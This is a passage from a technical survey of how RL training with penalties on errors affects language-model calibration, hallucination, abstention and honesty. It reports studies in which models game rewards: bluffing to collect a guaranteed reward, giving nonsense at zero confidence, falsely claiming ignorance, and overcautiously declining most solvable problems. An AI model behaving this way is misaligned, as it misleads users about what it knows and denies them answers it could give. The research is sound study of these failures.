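On-policy attempts consist mostly of likely tokens, which is probably why Zhu and colleagues saw little loss of entropy with penalties alone. But long solutions usually contain some unlikely tokens too. The narrowing in their GRPO run probably came mostly from the rewards, since rewards alone reduced pass@256 much further.

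Tang and colleagues built a method on this result. Early in training, it strengthens the penalty on the most likely tokens in wrong attempts and the reward for the least likely tokens in right ones, then gradually returns to normal weights. Keeping the extra weights too long made training collapse. The method raised the average score on five tests by 3.3 to 4.6 points over their baseline, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Zhu and colleagues' weighted combination gained only about one point in the same comparison. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rewards. A likely token in a wrong solution is also often a correct step or an ordinary word, so the penalty doesn't fall only on errors.

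### Outside mathematics

The evidence that penalties alone can match full RLVR comes almost entirely from mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The evidence that stronger penalties protect pass@k, including all of the results for ACE, also comes almost entirely from such problems. Logic puzzles can be checked reliably too, but penalties alone failed on most of them, so reliable checking doesn't guarantee that the method works.

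A few results extend beyond mathematics. Tang and colleagues trained only on mathematics but also tested their models on programming and difficult science questions, where their method scored 3 to 5 points higher than DAPO. Huo and colleagues report that SPS raised a small model's score on the same science questions from 14% to 30%. These questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score of 14% suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, so much of the improvement may come from better formatting.

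A less reliable checker would probably do more harm in training with penalties alone than in full RLVR. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of its notation, full RLVR can still reward other attempts that reach the same answer in a form the checker accepts. Training with penalties alone penalises the reasoning that produced the rejected answer, with no reward to offset this.

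## Does suppressing tempting errors improve calibration?

People who use a trained model rarely have a checker, so they need another way to tell which answers to trust. A well-calibrated model provides one, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Training against errors can improve or worsen this match, depending partly on what "confidence" means.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Answer probability* is the probability that the softmax gives to an answer. *Agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "80%". Researchers often count a hybrid as stated confidence too. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability of "yes". (ACE used "confidence" for something else, a rise in an answer's probability since training began.)

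For a one-word answer, the first two are nearly the same, because repeated sampling estimates the probability. They differ when the model reasons first, because once it has written out a solution, it gives the final answer a probability near 1, even if another attempt would have reached a different answer.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can differ from its probability of writing that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. On just 592 of the questions, the answer it was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct.

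### Measuring calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (q_i - z_i)^2$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, $q_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower value is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The model is 15 percentage points overconfident on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so the ECE is 0.09. The Brier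 score is 0.22.

A model that gets 70% of its answers right and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

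### One hundred questions the model can't tell apart

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20% on each of 100 questions. A is right on 50 of them, B on 30 and C on 20. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the questions, so training on one changes its probabilities on all of them. It gets 50 right if it always chooses A, and 38 on average if it samples from its probabilities.

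A developer now samples an answer to each question and penalises every error. On average, A is wrong 25 times, B 21 times and C 16 times. A receives the most penalties but still gains probability, because each penalty on B or C raises A's logit more than any other. For a small step *s*, the average logit changes per question are +0.06*s* for A, −0.024*s* for B and −0.036*s* for C. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities of the three answers, the expected share of right answers is 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*. This is highest when *a* is 1, so training does not stop at the right level of confidence. The model ends up certain of A and right half the time, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.5.

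If the developer instead collects only the 50 questions where A was wrong and penalises A on those, A loses probability on all 100 questions. B becomes the top answer, with a probability above 60%, but is correct only 30% of the time.

The table compares these two outcomes with those of other methods, assuming long training and a list of errors that the developer never updates.

| Training | A | B | C | Accuracy of top answer |
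|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Penalising A where it failed | near 0% | over 60% | under 40% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Same, plus unlikelihood loss on every wrong answer | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Same, but only on the likeliest wrong answer | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | tie (50% or 20%) |
| DPO, right answer over every wrong one (β = 0.1) | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
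| DPO, right answer over the likeliest wrong one | near 0% | near 0% | near 100% | 20% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on all 100 questions keeps the model calibrated because the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each answer is right. Fine-tuning on only the 50 where A is wrong would give B 60% and C 40%, so the damage in the second row comes largely from training only on questions the model got wrong.

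Negative examples needn't harm calibration. When the unlikelihood loss covers every wrong answer, the combined loss for each option is the standard log loss for predicting whether that option is right, which is also lowest at the true frequency. But a developer who penalises only the most tempting error never penalises C, because A or B is always more tempting. C's probability then rises above its true frequency, and with DPO it eventually overtakes A and B. Collecting new errors during training would prevent this, because C would become the most likely wrong answer on 80 questions as soon as it overtook them.

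DPO on every pair ranks the answers correctly but exaggerates the differences between their probabilities. If the model starts with probabilities $p$ that match the true frequencies, it ends with probabilities proportional to $p^{1+1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11.

A model can still state calibrated confidence when the probability it assigns to answer A has reached 100%. If it always answers A, A is correct half the time, and a Brier reward scores its stated confidence *q*, then its expected loss is 0.25 + (*q* − 0.5)², which is lowest when it states 50%.

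### Confidence after DPO and RLVR

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base versions of six open models with the versions trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised the ECE of the answer probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Presenting the questions in chat format raised the ECE further, to 0.22. When the models had to state a percentage for each option, the ECE was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the trained versions in chat format. This training has several stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from negative examples.

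Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods more directly in *Know When You're Wrong* by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer on four tasks, and as the probability of "yes" in response to "Is this answer correct?" on the other three.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
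| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

They conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both methods. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. The only clear decline was in DPO's AUROC. The DPO result is also weak evidence about plausible errors, because the rejected responses were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty strings.

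The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so Xie and colleagues describe the last row as restoring its calibration. However, they didn't measure the model's calibration before that training, and they didn't fine-tune their own GRPO and DPO models afterwards. The fine-tuning data also included right and wrong solutions with the correct verdict on each, so it trained confidence directly.

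GRPO trained the model on the same verdicts with a right-or-wrong reward, and its results on trivia questions look much like the 100-question example. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The table shows four of them.

| Group | Fine-tuned: confidence | Fine-tuned: accuracy | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 31% | 23% | 0% | 30% |
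| 5th | 46% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
| 6th | 64% | 64% | 96% | 67% |
| 7th | 78% | 81% | 100% | 79% |

With a right-or-wrong reward, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering "yes" with full confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "no" with full confidence otherwise. The GRPO model's confidence jumps from 1% to 96% just as accuracy crosses 50%.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

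One theorem seems to make calibration and factual accuracy incompatible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. They prove that for at least 99% of training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

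Here *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one such fact, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of true facts and *H* is the number of possible false ones. *H* is usually so much larger than *F* that the fraction hardly matters.

Suppose the training text is a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. Roughly half of all future posts will report lunches that aren't in the training text, so a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. The training text doesn't show which of these really happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the real ones, so the model will make up a lunch at least 49% of the time.

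The theorem uses a different notion of calibration from the rest of this section. It considers a model that generates text without being asked a question, and it requires the model's probabilities to match how often statements occur in real text. A model that answers questions can say it is 1% sure what somebody had for lunch and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination isn't inevitable. They point to GPT-4, where training after the initial stage reduced hallucinations but worsened calibration on a multiple-choice test.

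Their result also doesn't cover most of the errors that developers try to suppress. It gives no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to get facts wrong that appear several times in the training text. The bound also depends on assumptions about the unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of these assumptions, about how probable those facts are, the error term grows with the training set until the bound no longer rules anything out.

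Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the trade-off on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each list was a fact about a film, made up of two actors, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They trained each model on 5,000 lists and counted a generated list as a hallucination if it didn't match a real film. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 80%, hallucinations rose from about 0% to 45%.

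Miao and Kearns then counted some of the training examples twice, which made the models miscalibrated without changing which facts appeared once. Hallucinations fell by up to half. This intervention strengthened true statements and didn't penalise false ones, so it isn't evidence for training on negative examples. Some of the improvement may also come from models repeating familiar films more often. They also ran an experiment with the language model Gemini, but it varied how often facts were repeated, not calibration.

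### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and added a Brier term to the usual reward. They call the method RLCR:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

As before, *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*² for an answer with a chance *p* of being right. In the 100-question example, the expected reward is 0.25 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C, so the model does best by answering A and saying 50%.

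They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard to answer with certainty.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
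| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its scores are what one would expect if it said "100%" every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA still improved because it made fewer mistakes than before, but its ECE got worse on the six other tests.

Most of RLCR's improvement in the Brier score could come from lowering confidence on every answer. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, close to RLCR's 0.21. But RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model did learn, to some extent, to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of RLCR's improvement in ECE.

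Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that works out to the same formula, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the model had stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers. Afterwards, the figure was 3.9%. As a share of all answers, confident errors fell from about 58% to 2.5%, although the model still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong. (Guo and colleagues also describe using a language model to sort the errors by their reasoning, so it isn't entirely clear how they arrived at these shares.)

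The correctness term in the reward is essential. With the Brier term alone, A would score −0.25 on average, B −0.21 and C −0.16, so the model would score higher by giving a less likely answer, and highest by giving deliberate nonsense with a confidence of zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models do learn this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

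| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Same, with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, whereas an answer that is sure to be wrong gets a reward of zero if its stated confidence is zero. A model can therefore get more reward by giving up on hard questions. With the log score, giving up is better when *p* is below about 65%. Some of the trained models did reply "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

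Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while the RLCR reward left them fairly well calibrated. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' stated confidence mostly shifted as intended. All three models they tested were small, with about four billion parameters or fewer.

### Always 95% sure

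A model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics problem from three open models. All three mostly stated a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers, and stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty.

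This tendency is hard to train away for the same reason that a model is slow to learn a right answer it rarely samples. If the model outputs "95%" almost every time, it rarely samples "50%" and so learns very little about it.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model continued to use only a few confidence values. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise. The model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on one set of test problems than on an easier set, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower. Their final results are more favourable to RLCR, with AUROC averaging 0.82 across mathematics tests after RLCR, compared with 0.72 before any training.

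Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR:

1. Sample 50 answers to each problem and calculate the share that are right.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result. If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 70% for the right ones and 20% for the wrong ones, which averages out at 40%.
3. Train the model to state these targets, using the same number of examples for each value. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers, but learns confidence from all of them.

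The model learns to assign low confidence to wrong answers, but no training step directly lowers their probability. Adding this training before RLCR reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both.

The choice of reinforcement-learning method can also affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance events with a log-score reward. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. The study attributes the overconfidence to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts.

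Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and GRPO scores a group of predictions near 70% on a single outcome. If GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, the cases in which the event doesn't happen push the prediction down hard enough to balance the more frequent upward pushes. Dividing by the spread makes all the pushes about the same size, so the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the prediction climbs towards 100%. Tan and colleagues left this division out of their training.

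### Where the improvement comes from

Stated confidence improves more clearly than other kinds, and it improves because training targets it. The strongest evidence is a comparison in which Damani and colleagues kept the RLVR model's answers unchanged and trained a separate classifier to predict whether they were right. Using the classifier's predictions as the confidence reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03. On the six other tests, the classifier's ECE was 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21.

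Training for correctness also left the RLVR model with answer probabilities that carried information about its errors, although its stated confidence carried none. The probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC of 0.72 was slightly better than that of RLCR's stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues report that their supervised preparation also improved the calibration of answer probability and agreement, compared with RLCR alone. But a right-or-wrong reward by itself gives a model no reason to keep either one calibrated, and neither does RLCR, which scores only the confidence the model states.

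Plausible errors can improve confidence estimates without any training. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that a model may give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he or she was born in 1990. They have the model generate rival answers and rate its confidence in each one separately. They then divide its confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, which here lowers 60% to 50%. If the total is below 100%, the original confidence stands. A second model gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. The final score is the average of this corrected confidence and the agreement among samples.

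| Qwen3-8B on trivia questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.149 | 0.819 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| Confidence in its own answer (probability of "yes") | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Same, corrected for rival answers | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| Corrected confidence and agreement combined | 0.097 | 0.879 |

Even with 100 samples, agreement didn't match the combined method, which used five samples and five rival answers. The combined method works only if the model can still produce plausible rivals and assign them some confidence. Training that suppresses those rivals without making the model more accurate could therefore remove the evidence that its answer is doubtful.

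## Does it make a model more honest?

A model can have good evidence that an answer is doubtful and still state it as fact. Since nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs, a workable definition of honesty is that a model doesn't assert what it has reason to doubt. It might have reason to doubt an answer because it assigns the answer a low probability, reports low confidence in it when asked, or answers differently on repeated attempts.

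Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If one of these answers had been right, it would have been accurate but not honest, because the model gave different dates on its other attempts. "I don't know" would have been honest but would have scored zero on a test of accuracy.

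Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the difference on a larger scale in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, then repeated the test with a note telling the models to guess if unsure because only right answers would earn credit.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
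| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini was more accurate, but it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly. If its voluntary answers stayed the same in the second test, only about 9% of its additional guesses were right, compared with 43% of its voluntary answers.

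### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, because developers choose data, methods and models by such scores. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. RLVR creates the same incentive if its checker treats declining as an error. The argument doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from this incentive.

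The classic remedy is to make errors cost something. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A developer can choose the break-even confidence *t* and set the penalty to *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes the right-hand side equal to *t*.

| Cost of an error | Break-even confidence | Average score for an answer with a 70% chance |
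|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

A model should therefore need less doubt to decline a question when a wrong answer would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, but concede that real users rarely specify a threshold.

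They also tested whether leading models from 2025 were giving answers despite being uncertain. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
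| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one. Without it, the models asserted many answers that they contradicted on a second attempt, which is dishonest by the definition above. Yet every model would score lower with the check on a test that measures only accuracy. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

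A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. The researchers supplied all the answers, and three-quarters of them were wrong. On average, the models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

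### What should replace the error?

A developer can penalise a model's usual wrong answer on its own, or pair it with the right answer or with "I don't know". The best choice depends on whether the model has learned the fact.

Suppose two models each assign 50% probability to a tempting error and 5% to "I don't know". One has partly learned the fact and assigns 40% to the right answer and 5% to another error. The other hasn't learned it and assigns 5% to the right answer and 40% to that second error. The table shows the result of three training steps of size 1, using the softmax rules for a single penalty and for a pair.

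| Tempting error paired with | Right answer | All errors | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partly knows the fact** | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Nothing | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| The right answer | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 5% | 68% |
| **Doesn't know the fact** | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Nothing | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| The right answer | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| "I don't know" | 3% | 29% | 68% |

If the model partly knows the fact, suppressing the error is enough, and pairing the error with "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold an answer it nearly had. If the model doesn't know the fact, suppression alone makes the other error more likely. Pairing the error with the right answer fixes this one question but trains the model to assert something it had little reason to believe. Earlier experiments found that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less factual elsewhere. Pairing the error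 with "I don't know" removes as many errors without supplying the fact, and the model can give the same response to other questions it can't answer.

The unpaired case also shows a weakness in the definition of honesty. The model that hadn't learned the fact ends up giving the other error a probability of 93%, so repeated attempts will nearly always agree. Its answers now show little uncertainty, so it would pass a test of honesty based on agreement, although it has learned nothing more about the fact. A fairer test would use the model's uncertainty before training, or check how often it answers questions of this kind correctly.

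Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, based DPO pairs on what the model knew. They sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they treated the fact as unknown and preferred "I don't know" over a randomly chosen wrong answer. Otherwise, they preferred a right answer over a wrong one. This is a lenient test of knowledge, because a model that is right only once in 100 attempts will usually pass, so some of the pairs for "known" facts probably rewarded lucky guesses. According to *KARL* (2026), preference pairs for abstention require large amounts of carefully curated data.

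### Scoring errors and abstentions differently

Wei and colleagues' main method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. GRPO applies roughly this threshold to each group of attempts, because declining scores above the group's average whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones. With a right-or-wrong reward, declining scores −1 like any error, so it can never score above the average.

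The training data came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the tests used CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO, then three rounds with new pairs | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
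| DPO, then four rounds with new pairs | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most accurate model, but that model almost never declined to answer. The TruthRL model was right 7.8 points less often and wrong 28.9 points less often, so about one in five of its additional refusals replaced a right answer. That is worthwhile when the break-even confidence is 50%. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

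A single round of DPO barely reduced errors. Training on new pairs helped for three rounds, perhaps because the old errors had gone out of date, but a fourth round undid much of the improvement. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated training on fixed pairs can't balance trying new answers against using familiar ones, but didn't test this.

TruthRL reduced the number of right answers more when the model had no documents to consult. On MuSiQue, where questions require several steps, Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

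Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can also make it decline questions that it could have answered. In R-Tuning, the developer replaces the recorded answer with "I don't know" for every question the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues used this method to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG questions, then tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The original model had solved 83.0% of them. The fine-tuned model solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%, and most of the problems it declined were ones the original had solved. A model trained with TruthRL instead solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

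A developer can adjust how often a model declines by changing the reward for declining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 set the break-even confidence at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the models trained with them declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions on CRAG. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

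The checker matters at least as much. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined 96.4% of the CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. Correct answers mislabelled as wrong may have taught the model that answering is never rewarded.

### The hallucination tax

Ordinary RLVR can remove a model's existing willingness to decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with mathematics problems that have no single answer because some information is missing. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said the numbers started at 1. Without that detail, a model trained with ordinary RLVR assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. But the numbers could also run from 18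 to 52, with 21 erased.

Every problem told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On unanswerable problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before RLVR and 8% afterwards. RLVR made this worse, but the model had already been answering most of these problems.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them.

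| Model | Declined, unanswerable mathematics | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Right on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Each cell compares ordinary RLVR with the mixed training. The small mathematics model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to decline reliably.

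Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, all of those questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The study doesn't report how often the models declined ordinary factual questions. The training may also have rewarded declining some problems that had an answer. A language model made the unanswerable problems by changing existing ones, and a manual review of a sample found that about 13% of the changes had failed.

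*Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model that declines a question for explaining what information the question is missing. This reward should be harder to earn by declining indiscriminately, because the explanation has to fit the particular question.

### When "I don't know" is untrue

Declining can be dishonest too, if the model does know the answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty for errors can lead to this. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question instead of declining, and *q* the chance that its answer is right. Training pushes the logit for answering by an amount proportional to

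$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[q - L(1-q)\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the average score for answering, which is positive when the question is worth answering. But a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. If the model loses points on average, training lowers that shared tendency, and the model starts to decline easy questions as well as hard ones. Once *a* is close to zero, even an easy question barely raises it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its gradient contains the same factor *a*(1 − *a*), so it also fades.

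Within ten training steps, two language models stopped answering questions they could still solve. In a single run, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, later began answering again.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size a developer has chosen. Suppose a group has seven refusals, each with reward 0, and one answer with reward *r*. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the answer's score is +2.65 if *r* is positive and −2.65 if it is negative, regardless of the size of *r*. An error that loses 9 points then counts the same as one that loses 1, so the confidence at which answering breaks even with refusing falls from 90% to 50%.

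This doesn't affect TruthRL, where an error already loses 1 point. Its models also didn't stop answering altogether when they had no documents, even though they were right on fewer than half of the questions. So losing points on average is not enough to cause the collapse. The theory also depends on how the tendency to answer is shared across questions. The failure with the rule-based checker, however, does look like such a collapse.

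Che and colleagues propose having the model always answer and state its confidence during training, with a reward for both that is much like the one that improved calibration. The developer then withholds answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen level. This avoids the collapse they describe, but the model no longer decides when to stay silent.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model to falsely claim ignorance by rewarding it for declining to answer instead of penalizing errors. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right on 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error earns nothing, a reward above 0.70 for "I don't know" makes declining the better choice on average. When the reward was far enough above 0.70, the trained model answered at most a fifth of the problems.

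### What the model says and what it represents

Training might change what a model represents as true, or only what it says. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this with logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. If the model answered no, it had to list everything that did follow, and it earned a reward *r* only if a checker accepted the list. If it answered yes, it always earned at least a smaller reward *b*, even without a proof. The model could therefore bluff by answering yes when the conclusion didn't follow, and it would always be rewarded.

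If the model's lists are correct with probability *p*, honesty earns more reward on average than bluffing when *pr* > *b*. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time. In runs that started slightly below it, the outcome depended on whether the model's lists improved before bluffing became dominant. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95, honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. In four control runs, honest answers received *r* at random, with the same average reward, so improving the lists earned nothing extra. Honesty collapsed in all four.

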